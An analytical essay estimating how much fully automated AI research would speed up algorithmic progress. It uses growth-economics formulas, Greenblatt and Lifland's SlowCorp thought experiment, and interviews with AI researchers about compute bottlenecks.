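# How much algorithmic progress would speed up if AI research were fully automated: research speed, number of researchers and compute

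## The three inputs to algorithmic progress and how they are combined

AI companies make their models more capable by training them on more chips and by finding better training methods. Algorithmic progress, sometimes called software progress, is improvement in these methods, which lets the same amount of computation produce a more capable model. Human researchers still direct most of this work. If AI research were fully automated, AI systems would do every research and engineering task at a company at least as well as its human staff. The company could then run far more researchers, each thinking far faster than a person, on the same number of chips. How much faster its algorithms would improve depends on how much research speed, the number of researchers and computing power (compute) each contribute, and on how far more of one can make up for a shortage of another.

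In 2019, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for seven days, at a cost of about $43,000. By late January 2026, a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips could train a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on the same 22 tests in 3.04 hours, for about $73. Newer hardware accounts for part of that 600-fold fall in cost. Over the following week, changes to the training recipe, including 8-bit arithmetic and a larger batch of text per training step, cut the time on the same kind of server to 2.76 hours. That 9 percent reduction came entirely from algorithmic progress, not from better hardware.

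Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. They attribute a 700-fold fall in GPT-2's training time since 2019 to algorithms. This figure is probably too high, because they give no source for it and it exceeds the total fall in cost given above, which includes hardware improvements. The estimates they collect from larger sets of models show algorithmic efficiency growing between 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and 10-fold a year for the entire training process. They use threefold a year in their own calculations.

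Here, a speed-up is the rate of algorithmic progress divided by the rate human researchers would achieve with the same compute. If efficiency normally triples each year, a speed-up of 2 means a ninefold gain in a year. A speed-up of 10 means ten years of tripling in one year, a gain of about 59,000-fold, if that many improvements are left to find.

### Researchers and experiments

Research labour varies in speed, quantity and quality. Serial speed is how many times faster than a human one researcher thinks and works. Parallel copies are the researchers, human or AI, who work at the same time. Labour quality covers everything that makes an hour of one person's work worth more than an hour of another's, including research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland specify all three for each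 company in a thought experiment, though the three change together from one company to the next. They are worth distinguishing because a factor of 50 in one is worth much more than a factor of 50 in another.

Compute is an input to algorithmic progress because researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new method works. They train models with and without it, often at small scale, and compare the results. Experiment compute is the chip time used for these trials, not for the final training run of a product. It makes up most of a laboratory's research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research institute Epoch AI that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs about 10 percent.

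Running AI researchers would be a third use of the same chips, leaving fewer for experiments as the number of copies grows. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running them.

### Fifty researchers and one researcher fifty times faster

When development of IBM's OS/360 operating system fell behind in the 1960s, its manager, Fred Brooks, added programmers. He later concluded that this had delayed the project further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he stated what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." New people take time to become useful, and experienced people have to stop and teach them. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows roughly with the square of the headcount: 10 people form 45 pairs, and 500 people form 124,750. Some tasks, such as pregnancy in Brooks's example, cannot be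 divided among more people to finish sooner.

Brooks's law concerns projects that are already late, and Brooks himself called it an outrageous oversimplification. It still implies that a research laboratory with 50 times the staff would get much less than 50 times as much done, though not that it would get less done than before. Research also loses effort to duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes". Many groups look for the same improvement at once, and when one finds it, the others have largely wasted their effort.

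The parallelization exponent λ (lambda) can summarize all these losses in one number. Multiplying the number of researchers by N multiplies effective labour by N^λ. At λ = 1 nothing is lost, and at λ = 0 extra researchers add nothing. Fifty times as many researchers provide about 15 times the effective labour at λ = 0.7, but only about 3.2 times at λ = 0.3. The exponent can change as a company grows. Greenblatt and Lifland assume 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000, because the penalties worsen with size.

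One researcher who works 50 times faster avoids these losses because she doesn't have to brief anyone, doesn't duplicate anyone's work, and knows the result of each step before she starts the next. She therefore gets the full 50-fold speedup, at least in thinking and writing code. To match her by hiring, a laboratory would need about 270 times as many people at λ = 0.7 and about 460,000 times as many at λ = 0.3.

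It is unclear how well values of λ for human researchers apply to AI. Copies of a model could share what one of them has learned, which would reduce the time spent teaching and talking, and Greenblatt and Lifland expect AI systems to coordinate better than people do. But copies may also think alike, so a thousand of them might pursue the same few ideas where a thousand people would pursue a wider range, which would lower λ. Greenblatt and Lifland recognize this problem and assume that the company has solved it.

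### Why speed is not free

Automating AI research speeds up only the researchers. If everything else in the laboratory, including chips, networks and deliveries, also ran 50 times faster, progress would be 50 times faster too. At 50 times human speed, a researcher does a year's worth of thinking and working (a subjective year) in 7.3 calendar days, while the chips deliver one fiftieth of a year's computation. A training run that takes a calendar week therefore takes almost a year of the researcher's time. If the laboratory also has 50 times as many researchers, each subjective researcher-year comes with 1/2,500 of the compute that a human researcher-year had.

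Fast researchers therefore have a lot of time to think between results, and the value of their speed depends on how much compute that thinking can save. They can plan experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts, or get the same information from a smaller model. Greenblatt and Lifland describe an extreme limit at which researchers have done all the useful theory and know which experiments are best to run, so more thought would add nothing. They see no particular reason to believe that current research is close to this limit, though nobody has measured how close it is.

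### The Jones law of idea production

Most quantitative work on the question starts from a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed for whole economies. In many growth models of the early 1990s, more researchers meant permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized countries contradicted this prediction and put forward a modified model. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, restates its central equation, which in slightly simplified form is

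Ȧ = ν · L^λ · A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas. Applied to AI, it is algorithmic efficiency.
- Ȧ ("A-dot") is the rate at which A grows, in new ideas per unit of time.
- L is the number of researchers. Jones weights them by education.
- λ is the parallelization exponent, below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.
- φ (phi) is the effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones.
- ν (nu) is a constant that sets the scale.

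The exponent φ is the net result of two opposite effects. Earlier ideas can help researchers find later ones, which raises φ. Economists call this "standing on shoulders." Researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first, and this "fishing out" lowers φ because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Jones assumes φ is below 1.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, Ȧ/A = ν · L^λ · A^(φ−1). When a laboratory multiplies its researchers by N, the growth rate is immediately multiplied by N^λ, because A has not yet changed. If the number of researchers then stays constant, A rises and, with φ below 1, the growth rate falls again. Keeping the growth rate steady therefore requires the number of researchers to keep growing exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found this pattern.

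The law has no separate term for speed. If L is total researcher-hours, a researcher working at 50 times human speed counts as 50 people, and the duplication penalty wrongly reduces their contribution from 50 to 3.2 at λ = 0.3. Writing effective labour as s · N^λ, where s is serial speed and N is the number of researchers, avoids this error by keeping speed outside the exponent. Labour quality poses a similar problem. Jones weights researchers by education, which also puts skill inside the exponent, so doubling everyone's skill helps no more than doubling the headcount.

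Compute is also missing. That may be tolerable for an economy's whole research effort, but in AI, labour and compute have grown together. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, on figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The historical record therefore contains little direct evidence on what happens when labour multiplies but compute does not.

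### Combining labour with compute

The simplest formula with both inputs is the Cobb-Douglas function, R = L^α · E^(1−α), where R is total research effort, L is effective labour, E is experiment compute and α is a number between 0 and 1. One percent more labour yields α percent more research effort, whatever the amounts of labour and compute. If compute is fixed and α = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort tenfold.

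A company's spending can help estimate α. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company buys its inputs in the cheapest possible mix, the share of spending that goes to an input equals the percentage gain in research effort from one percent more of it. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. This is not quite the share of research spending that the formula calls for, but if α were a third, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 4.6 times. However, a spending share describes small changes around the current mix, so applying it to a hundredfold change assumes that the Cobb-Douglas form holds far beyond anything a laboratory has tried.

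That form builds in a strong assumption, namely that enough labour can always compensate for scarce compute. Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate how this could fail with a farm that grows wheat from land and water: with a hundredth of the water it would produce far less, while a hundred times the water would hardly help. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function covers both possibilities:

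R = [a · L^ρ + (1−a) · E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

L and E are now multiples of their present levels, and a is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is near 0, the scarcer input determines the rate of progress. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and when it is above 1, either input can largely replace the other. The table shows the effect of a hundredfold increase in effective labour when compute is fixed and the two inputs have equal weights (a = 0.5).

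| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | none |
| 2 | 30 | none |

The ceiling appears whenever σ is below 1, because ρ is then negative and the labour term shrinks toward zero as labour grows, leaving only a term that depends on compute. If σ is only slightly below 1, the ceiling can be so high that it hardly matters at first. At σ = 0.5, the company has almost exhausted the gain after the hundredfold increase in labour, and it makes little difference whether that labour came from faster research or more researchers. Much of the disagreement about automated research is therefore disagreement about σ. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, have tried to estimate it from laboratory data, with inconclusive results.

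### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl found a similar ceiling in 1967 when he worked out how much faster a program runs if extra processors speed up only part of it. If work that took a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / [(1−p) + p/s] times faster. If 95 percent of a research project's time goes to work that becomes 50 times faster and the other 5 percent doesn't change, the project takes 0.05 + 0.019 = 0.069 of its original time, a speed-up of about 14.5. Even if that work became infinitely fast, the speed-up would be only 20.

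Under full automation, the slow 5 percent would be time spent waiting, mostly for experiments to finish, since by definition no tasks would be left that only humans can do.

The formula has the same algebraic form as the CES function with σ = 0.5 and fixed compute, with p in place of the weight on labour. It is therefore a fairly pessimistic assumption about substitution. It also assumes a fixed list of steps, but when experiments become the slow part, researchers have a strong incentive to reorganise their work and run fewer of them. How far they can do so is an empirical question.

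Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the algorithms themselves. If training requires two processes that each use compute, and AI is good at improving only one, progress is fast at first but stalls as the other process comes to account for nearly all the compute used. If each process initially used half the compute, eliminating one's share entirely would at most double overall efficiency.

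### The initial speed-up and sustained acceleration

Everything so far concerns how much progress speeds up when AI takes over the research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, treats whether progress then keeps accelerating as a separate question. Once AI does the research, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who improve the software again. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas works against this feedback loop.

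The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

In Forethought's example, a system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of it, so its input grows by 1 percent per period. If output doubles each time input doubles, growth stays at 1 percent. If output quadruples each time input doubles (r = 2), growth rises to 2 percent when input reaches 400 units and to 4 percent at 800. No system's growth can keep accelerating forever, and r drops below 1 as the system nears physical limits.

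In the Jones law, r equals λ/(1−φ), so λ affects both the initial jump and what follows, while φ affects only what follows. A laboratory could see a tenfold speed-up that fades within months because the remaining ideas are hard to find, or a twofold one that keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues add that acceleration depends not only on the return to research but also on how much AI capabilities rise with better algorithms and how much research effort rises with greater capabilities. Scarce experiment compute would weaken the link from capabilities to research effort, so a low σ can both shrink the initial jump and prevent the acceleration that might have followed.

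## Three imaginary companies with equal compute and different researchers

No AI laboratory has had 150 times the usual research labour with the usual number of chips, so nobody has measured how much the extra labour would speed up progress. Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much progress a laboratory would lose if its researchers became slower, fewer and less able, and then argue that a comparable improvement should bring a comparable gain. They call this an intuition pump, an imaginary case that draws out a judgement people already hold. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, did most of the writing, and the estimates are his.

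*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) compares three companies. An H100-year is one Nvidia H100 chip running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stands for | NormalCorp with staff 50 times slower, a fifth as numerous and never better than today's median | A future leading AI company | A future company with fully automated AI research |
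| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | Median of a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Cumulative compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

All three companies end up with the same amount of computation because SlowCorp has many more chips to make up for having less time. The number of chips per researcher falls from 625,000 at SlowCorp to 2,500 at NormalCorp and one at AutomatedCorp. NormalCorp is what a leading company might look like after a few years of aggressive hiring. It has about 300 people with long experience in AI and perhaps a fifth of the 1,000 best people in the field, but most of its staff are closer to typical technology workers.

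Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match the algorithmic progress that SlowCorp makes in its week. NormalCorp would have used only a tenth of its compute by then, so his guess implies that SlowCorp gets no more progress from 10 million H100-years than NormalCorp gets from 1 million.

The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp looks at least as large as the previous one. Researchers again get 50 times as much time, their number grows 50-fold instead of fivefold, and their quality improves again. Greenblatt concludes that AutomatedCorp should make at least about 10 times as much progress as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times.

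By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, because compute determines the pace and both have the same amount, should expect automation to speed up progress only a little. But people who think SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp only slightly better, have to explain why extra labour stops being useful so close to the amount that companies happen to have now.

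Greenblatt considers the size of this jump the biggest point of disagreement about whether automation would make AI progress much faster. If the speed-up exceeds 20-fold and the company reaches this stage before 2032 with nothing outside holding it back, he expects at least three years' worth of overall AI progress within a year, where "overall" includes the progress that normally comes from adding chips. He does not claim that a 20-fold speed-up would deliver 20 years of progress in the first year, since the speed-up might soon fade.

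### One calendar year at 50 times human speed

The 50 years in AutomatedCorp's column stand for one calendar year at a real automated company, whose researchers would work at 50 times human speed. In each of their subjective years, 10 million chips would deliver only as much compute as 200,000 chips do in a calendar year. Greenblatt estimates that OpenAI already had one and a half to three times that many in 2025.

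This equivalence holds for the amount of compute but not for its timing. In the thought experiment, AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years on a single training run using 50,000 chips. A real automated company would have to finish that run in a tenth of a calendar year on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if it can divide the work among that many. Greenblatt and Lifland therefore tell readers not to count long runs as an advantage for AutomatedCorp, and to ignore any trouble SlowCorp would have in spreading its work over 500 million chips. If some experiments take a minimum time no matter how many chips they use, this instruction makes AutomatedCorp look better than it should.

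Greenblatt assumes that a fifth of an H100 can run one AI researcher at human speed. A researcher at 50 times human speed then needs about 10 chips, so AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers would use 2 million of its 10 million chips. The comparison does not subtract these chips from AutomatedCorp's compute. Under a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, losing a fifth of experiment compute would reduce progress by about 11 percent.

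However, experiments might not lose chips at all. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI was using about 50% of its compute for experiments, 25% for large training runs and 25% to serve customers. After automation, he imagined 60% going to experiments, 20% to training and 20% to running AI researchers, with almost none left for customers. He called these figures very speculative.

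A company that can run such capable researchers on so little compute must already have much better algorithms, which also reduce the compute its experiments need. Greenblatt suggests that training a model about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, might then take 15,000 H100-hours, or roughly a week on 100 chips. If AutomatedCorp spent three-fifths of its compute on such runs, it could do about 3.5 million of them in a calendar year. That is an enormous number by present standards, but only 17 or 18 per AI researcher, or one every three subjective years.

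The factor of 50 combines faster thinking with a factor of 3 for working around the clock, and an allowance for better coordination and for passing easy tasks to weaker models that finish them faster. Greenblatt took the speed and the number of copies from the scenario *AI 2027*, and says his own estimates are similar. These numbers describe a company some time after full automation, when the cost of running the researchers has fallen. His best guess of 20 applies to that later period, because on the first day there might be fewer researchers, working more slowly.

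### Why a step up might be worth less than a step down

The inference from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp fails if the two steps differ in an important way. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several such differences and designed the comparison to cancel one of them, the diminishing returns to extra staff. With their parallelization exponents, cutting headcount fivefold reduces effective labour by a factor of 5^0.7, or about 3.1, and increasing headcount 50-fold raises it by a factor of 50^0.3, or about 3.2.

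One commenter on the post still thought a speed-up of 10 more likely than 20, because 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Another participant replied that the increase in headcount mattered less than the increase in research speed. Even with an exponent of 0.4 on headcount, about the lowest that participant had heard of, 50 times as many workers would be worth about a fivefold increase in speed, and AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times faster. The reply is sound on this narrow point, since labour would still rise 50-fold from speed alone if the additional copies added nothing.

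People need time to start a project and to switch between tasks, so a year may be worth much more than 50 separate weeks. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest ignoring these costs, or giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total compute. They note that 50 years might likewise be worth more than 50 separate years, but Greenblatt expects that going from a year to a week would hurt more than going from a year to 50 years would help. The one-week version of SlowCorp therefore somewhat exaggerates the effect of having less time, and the two-week version is a better comparison.

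The change in quality is uneven too. SlowCorp loses its best researchers but keeps the same median, whereas AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of the best. If a few outstanding people produce most of the important ideas, losing them would be a disaster, and having 200,000 of them might add much less. Greenblatt and Lifland describe a version without this flaw. It lowers the ability of every SlowCorp researcher by the gap between the median and the best few, and raises the ability of every AutomatedCorp researcher by the same amount, which makes AutomatedCorp's best far better than any human. They kept the simpler version because abilities within the human range are easier for readers to picture, and because they expect early automation to look more like many copies at the top human level. That is reasonable for describing AutomatedCorp, but the asymmetry remains, so any part of SlowCorp's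 handicap that comes from missing its best people is weak evidence about AutomatedCorp's advantage.

### Seven orders of magnitude of compute

The strongest objection is the one behind Greenblatt and Lifland's wheat farm example. A sensible company hires people and buys chips until an extra dollar spent on either brings the same benefit. If labour and compute complement each other strongly, that puts the company near a bend in the curve, where removing labour would do great harm but adding more would do little good.

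Greenblatt doubts that this makes a big difference, mainly because of the history of AI research. Research in 2025 used more than 10 million times as much compute as in 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet began the deep-learning boom. If labour and compute were useful only within a narrow range of proportions, that growth should have pushed the field far outside the range. He adds that a company cannot choose its labour as freely as its chips, because it cannot hire people who think many times faster at any salary. So there is no particular reason for today's labour to be exactly at the point where adding more stops helping.

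A commenter objected that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, rather than on total compute. The commenter argued that this number has not risen with total compute because the largest runs have grown too. Ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. The commenter doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have produced today's reasoning models, or the methods for training models on human feedback and teaching them to use software tools.

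The writer answered, with low confidence, that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller training run, of about 10^25 operations, and do many experiments close to that size. It would then use perhaps 1,000 times less training compute, which the writer equated with losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress. With a tenfold speed-up, the company would recover that in about five months.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were a hard limit on algorithmic progress, that progress should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did.

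This is good evidence against a hard limit, but it also weakens Greenblatt's historical argument. If large experiments are the input that matters, that input has changed far less than 10-million-fold, and the years since AlexNet are much weaker evidence about what happens when labour and experiments are badly out of proportion.

### Slow aliens and the saturation objection

Some people conclude from a detailed view of how AI research works that faster researchers would gain little. They may think, for example, that laboratories already use their compute about as well as anyone could. Greenblatt is sceptical because he does not see how anyone could become confident of this without varying the amount of labour and observing the result. People with this view must also believe that researchers at a real SlowCorp would have seen something different and drawn a different conclusion.

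He and Lifland imagine aliens who have about as much compute as humans but are 50 times slower, and whose best AI researchers are only as good as the median human one. The aliens could imagine the same three companies and ask how much automation would help them. Their step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp would be very similar to the human step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. An alien sceptic could argue that compute determines how fast research goes and that faster minds would add little. Anyone who thinks human laboratories would easily outperform SlowCorp must think the alien sceptic is wrong.

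The aliens could also make a general argument for a compute bottleneck, such as an analogy with manufacturing, and they would reach the wrong conclusion. People who have only such arguments cannot tell whether they are in the aliens' position. Greenblatt and Lifland conclude that such people should expect about the same multiplier from either step, unless they have evidence specific to the present amounts of labour and compute, either from experiments or from a reliable analysis of how research works.

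Aliens with 625,000 chips per researcher would probably struggle to keep them busy, and would gain little from buying more. Human companies keep spending heavily on chips, which suggests that they are less short of labour than the aliens. They can therefore learn something about their position from what an additional chip or researcher is worth to them. But they can't learn from this how quickly the value of labour would fall if they had 100 times as much labour, which is what the disagreement is about.

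### Which SlowCorp is the right comparison

A commenter on the post argued that most people picture SlowCorp incorrectly, as a present-day laboratory with most of its labour removed and 625,000 chips for each remaining researcher that nobody knows how to use. SlowCorp could not complete a normal pretraining run, because those take longer than a week. Much of its difficulty would come from using methods suited to a different ratio of labour to compute. AutomatedCorp would not gain a corresponding advantage. If anything, it would face the same problem, although its researchers would have plenty of time to solve it.

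The commenter suggests a better comparison would be a SlowCorp from a world where labour has always been this scarce. Companies there would have designed training runs to spread over many more chips and finish in a day. They would have automated the search for good training settings, and started working one or two years earlier on models that improve their answers by computing for longer. This SlowCorp would still be slower than a human laboratory, but less hampered than the one most readers imagine. The commenter could not say how much slower, and this version of the thought experiment gave them no intuition at all.

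This objection weakens the argument more than any of the asymmetries in the original post, because the argument depends on readers reliably judging how badly SlowCorp would do. If they base that judgement on a picture of a lab in disarray, they will overestimate how much scarce labour slows progress in the long run, and so how much abundant labour would speed it up.

Forethought makes a related point that is more favourable to automation. It builds on Charles Jones's suggestion that labour and capital are poor substitutes for each other in the short run but much better ones in the long run, because firms invent production methods that suit the new mix of the two. Human firms need years to do this, but Forethought argues that fast AI researchers might reorganize their work within days or weeks. AutomatedCorp would then have a chance to adapt, which SlowCorp would not have in its single week.

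Another commenter could not ignore the timing of the chips, despite the instruction to do so, and proposed a different SlowCorp. Its 800 researchers work one four-hour session a year for 50 years, while 200,000 chips run throughout. Total labour and compute are about the same as before, but experiments have time to finish between sessions. The commenter expected this company to achieve much more than the original. Greenblatt suggested imagining instead that each of SlowCorp's chips is 50 times faster, and the commenter replied that its networks, deliveries and sources of data would have to be 50 times faster too. Readers who don't set these delays aside will blame SlowCorp's lack of labour for losses that the delays cause.

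### A numerical test of the symmetry

The calculations below use the Cobb-Douglas and CES formulas to find when a large loss at SlowCorp implies a large gain at AutomatedCorp. These calculations are not Greenblatt and Lifland's, but they use the thought experiment's numbers for speed and headcount. They leave out researcher quality, which has no agreed numerical measure.

Cumulative compute is set at 1 for all three companies, and so is NormalCorp's labour. AutomatedCorp's labour is then 50 × 50^0.3, or about 162, and SlowCorp's is 1 / (50 × 5^0.7), or about 1/154. Labour and compute have equal weights. At σ = 0.5, for example, AutomatedCorp's research effort is 1 / (0.5/162 + 0.5), or 1.99, and SlowCorp's is 1 / (0.5 × 154 + 0.5), or about 1/78.

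The last column of the table shows AutomatedCorp's gain when the weight on labour is set so that the formula matches Greenblatt's guess that SlowCorp achieves a tenth as much as NormalCorp.

| Substitution between labour and compute | SlowCorp's loss | AutomatedCorp's gain | AutomatedCorp's gain if SlowCorp's loss is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 78 times | 2.0 times | 1.06 times |
| ρ = −0.155 (σ ≈ 0.87) | 20 times | 7.8 times | 4.1 times |
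| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 12.4 times | 12.7 times | 10.2 times |
| σ = 2 | 3.4 times | 47 times | 94 times |

The value ρ = −0.155 comes from the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of automated AI research. At this value, the inputs complement each other only mildly, yet the gain is already well under half the loss.

Only the Cobb-Douglas row is symmetrical, because there the value of another percent of labour is constant. When σ is below 1, that value shrinks as labour grows, so multiplying labour by some factor speeds progress up less than dividing it by the same factor slows progress down. When σ is above 1, the value rises as labour grows, and automation speeds progress up more than symmetry would suggest. As the last column shows, two people can agree that SlowCorp would progress 10 times more slowly and still disagree about whether full automation would multiply progress by 10 or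 raise it by 6 percent.

Even in the symmetrical case, the size of the gain depends on the weight given to labour. If that weight were a third, which is close to salaries' share of the cost of training models, Cobb-Douglas would give a loss and a gain of a factor of about 5.4 each. If labour and compute had equal weights, the gain would reach Greenblatt's best guess of 20 only if the higher quality of AutomatedCorp's researchers were equivalent to a further 2.5-fold increase in labour.

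If σ were 0.5 and labour and compute had equal weights at NormalCorp, one percent more labour would raise SlowCorp's research effort by 0.99 percent, and one percent more compute would raise it by less than 0.01 percent. The slow aliens there would soon notice that extra compute barely helped them. At ρ = −0.155, the figures would be 0.69 and 0.31 percent, compared with 0.5 and 0.5 at NormalCorp, and the aliens might easily miss the difference without careful measurement. The thought experiment is therefore a stronger argument against mild complementarity than against a severe bottleneck.

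The history since AlexNet is more useful as evidence against a severe bottleneck. Suppose again that labour and compute have equal weights today, and that in 2012 labour was the same but compute was 10 million times smaller. At σ = 0.5, one percent more labour in 2012 would have raised research effort by a ten-millionth of a percent, so additional researchers would have been practically useless. That is very hard to believe of a period when a few good ideas changed the field. At ρ = −0.155, the increase is about 0.08 percent, which is low but not absurd. Labour has actually grown since 2012, which makes both figures less extreme. This history is therefore strong evidence against the first row of the table, at least if total compute is the right input, but it doesn't distinguish the second row from the third.

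Estimates from other industries do not settle the choice. Forethought reports that they put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, a range that includes the first two rows. It gives them little weight because they usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and because they measure the effect of having more workers, not faster or cleverer ones. Forethought considers values between −0.2 and 0 most likely for AI research, partly because any value below −0.3 would cap the speed-up at less than 10 even with unlimited superintelligent labour, which it finds implausible. A sceptic who expects a low ceiling on what abundant labour could achieve has no reason to share that judgement.

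The thought experiment does show that three beliefs are inconsistent: that SlowCorp would fall far behind, that AutomatedCorp would gain little, and that each percent of additional labour is worth about the same at all three companies. Someone who holds the first two has to say at what level of labour each additional percent becomes less valuable, and why that level is close to today's. Greenblatt and Lifland are right that general appeals to bottlenecks seldom do this.

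Besides consistency, their figures of 10 and 20 require the third belief to be true, or nearly true, while labour grows about 25,000-fold from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp, and readers to be right about how badly SlowCorp would do. A modest failure of the third belief would still leave a large speed-up, such as the 7.8 in the second row, but strong complementarity would leave almost none, however badly SlowCorp did.

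## What AI researchers expect from 900 times more research labour

Greenblatt's guess of 20 rests on one person's judgement of how badly a slow company would do. In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about a similar scenario, for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In it, 30 AI copies replace each employee of the researcher's company. The copies have the employee's abilities but work 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies run on additional chips.

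The interviewers first asked each researcher to pick a past project that had lasted at least a month. They asked how long it would have taken with this workforce and what would have stopped it from going faster. They then asked how soon AI companies would make the progress that normally takes 3, 10 or 30 years. Finally, they read out possible ways around a shortage of compute and asked how much each would help.

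### Estimates from 1.5 to 20

The last column divides the years of normal progress by the years each researcher thought they would take.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Overall AI progress | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years' worth in 2 years; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20 |
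| 4 | 10 | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years; 10 in 3 or 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 and notes that the researchers were very uncertain. For the shortest period each researcher considered, the median answer is 3.3.

The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 1's estimate doubles as the period gets longer, while Researcher 4's falls from 10 to about 3. One interviewee expected diminishing returns once the company had made the easy improvements, unless compute grew too. Another expected a change as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, within 3 to 10 years, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it. The figures are rough, and Researcher 5's are inconsistent, since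 he or she thought ten years' progress might take one year but also that the first three years' worth would take just as long.

These speed-ups apply to AI progress as a whole, including the part that comes from adding chips, which the scenario does not accelerate, so algorithmic progress would have to speed up by more than the table's figures. If half of normal progress came from extra compute, an overall speed-up of S would require algorithmic progress to be 2S − 1 times faster. Researcher 1's 1.5 would become 2, the middle answer would become 5.7, and Researcher 3's 20 would become 39.

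The CES formula helps compare these answers. At λ = 0.3, 30 times as many copies working 30 times as fast provide about 83 times the effective labour. With equal weights on labour and compute, research effort then rises 2.0-fold at σ = 0.5, 6.3-fold at σ ≈ 0.87 (ρ = −0.155) and 9.1-fold under Cobb-Douglas. The lowest answer is compatible with a severe bottleneck, the middle one with mild complementarity, and the highest with labour replacing compute more easily than Cobb-Douglas allows, so the answers do little to narrow down σ. The comparison is loose, because the formula gives the initial jump and the researchers were thinking about several years.

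### What the extra researchers would wait for

Most of the five researchers named the time needed to run experiments as the main limit. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so abundant labour would not produce an enormous speed-up.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month at an AI company. Most of the compute goes to one big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does one small training run a week, after even smaller runs to find bugs. The best ideas go through larger tests and eventually into the big run. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments. If coding became 100 times faster, each team would be ready for its next experiment sooner, but the company would have no more chip time to give it. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore expect research as a whole to speed up by much less than 100 times.

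A different limit is data from the physical world. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors need real measurements, which arrive very slowly compared with the speed at which automated researchers would think. The interviewee suggested using the extra labour to build laboratories that deliver these measurements faster. In Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra summarises a related argument by Narayanan that products such as self-driving cars improve only after failing in real use, which takes time, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. These delays would limit what AI can do in such fields more than they would limit improvements in training methods, which researchers can test on chips.

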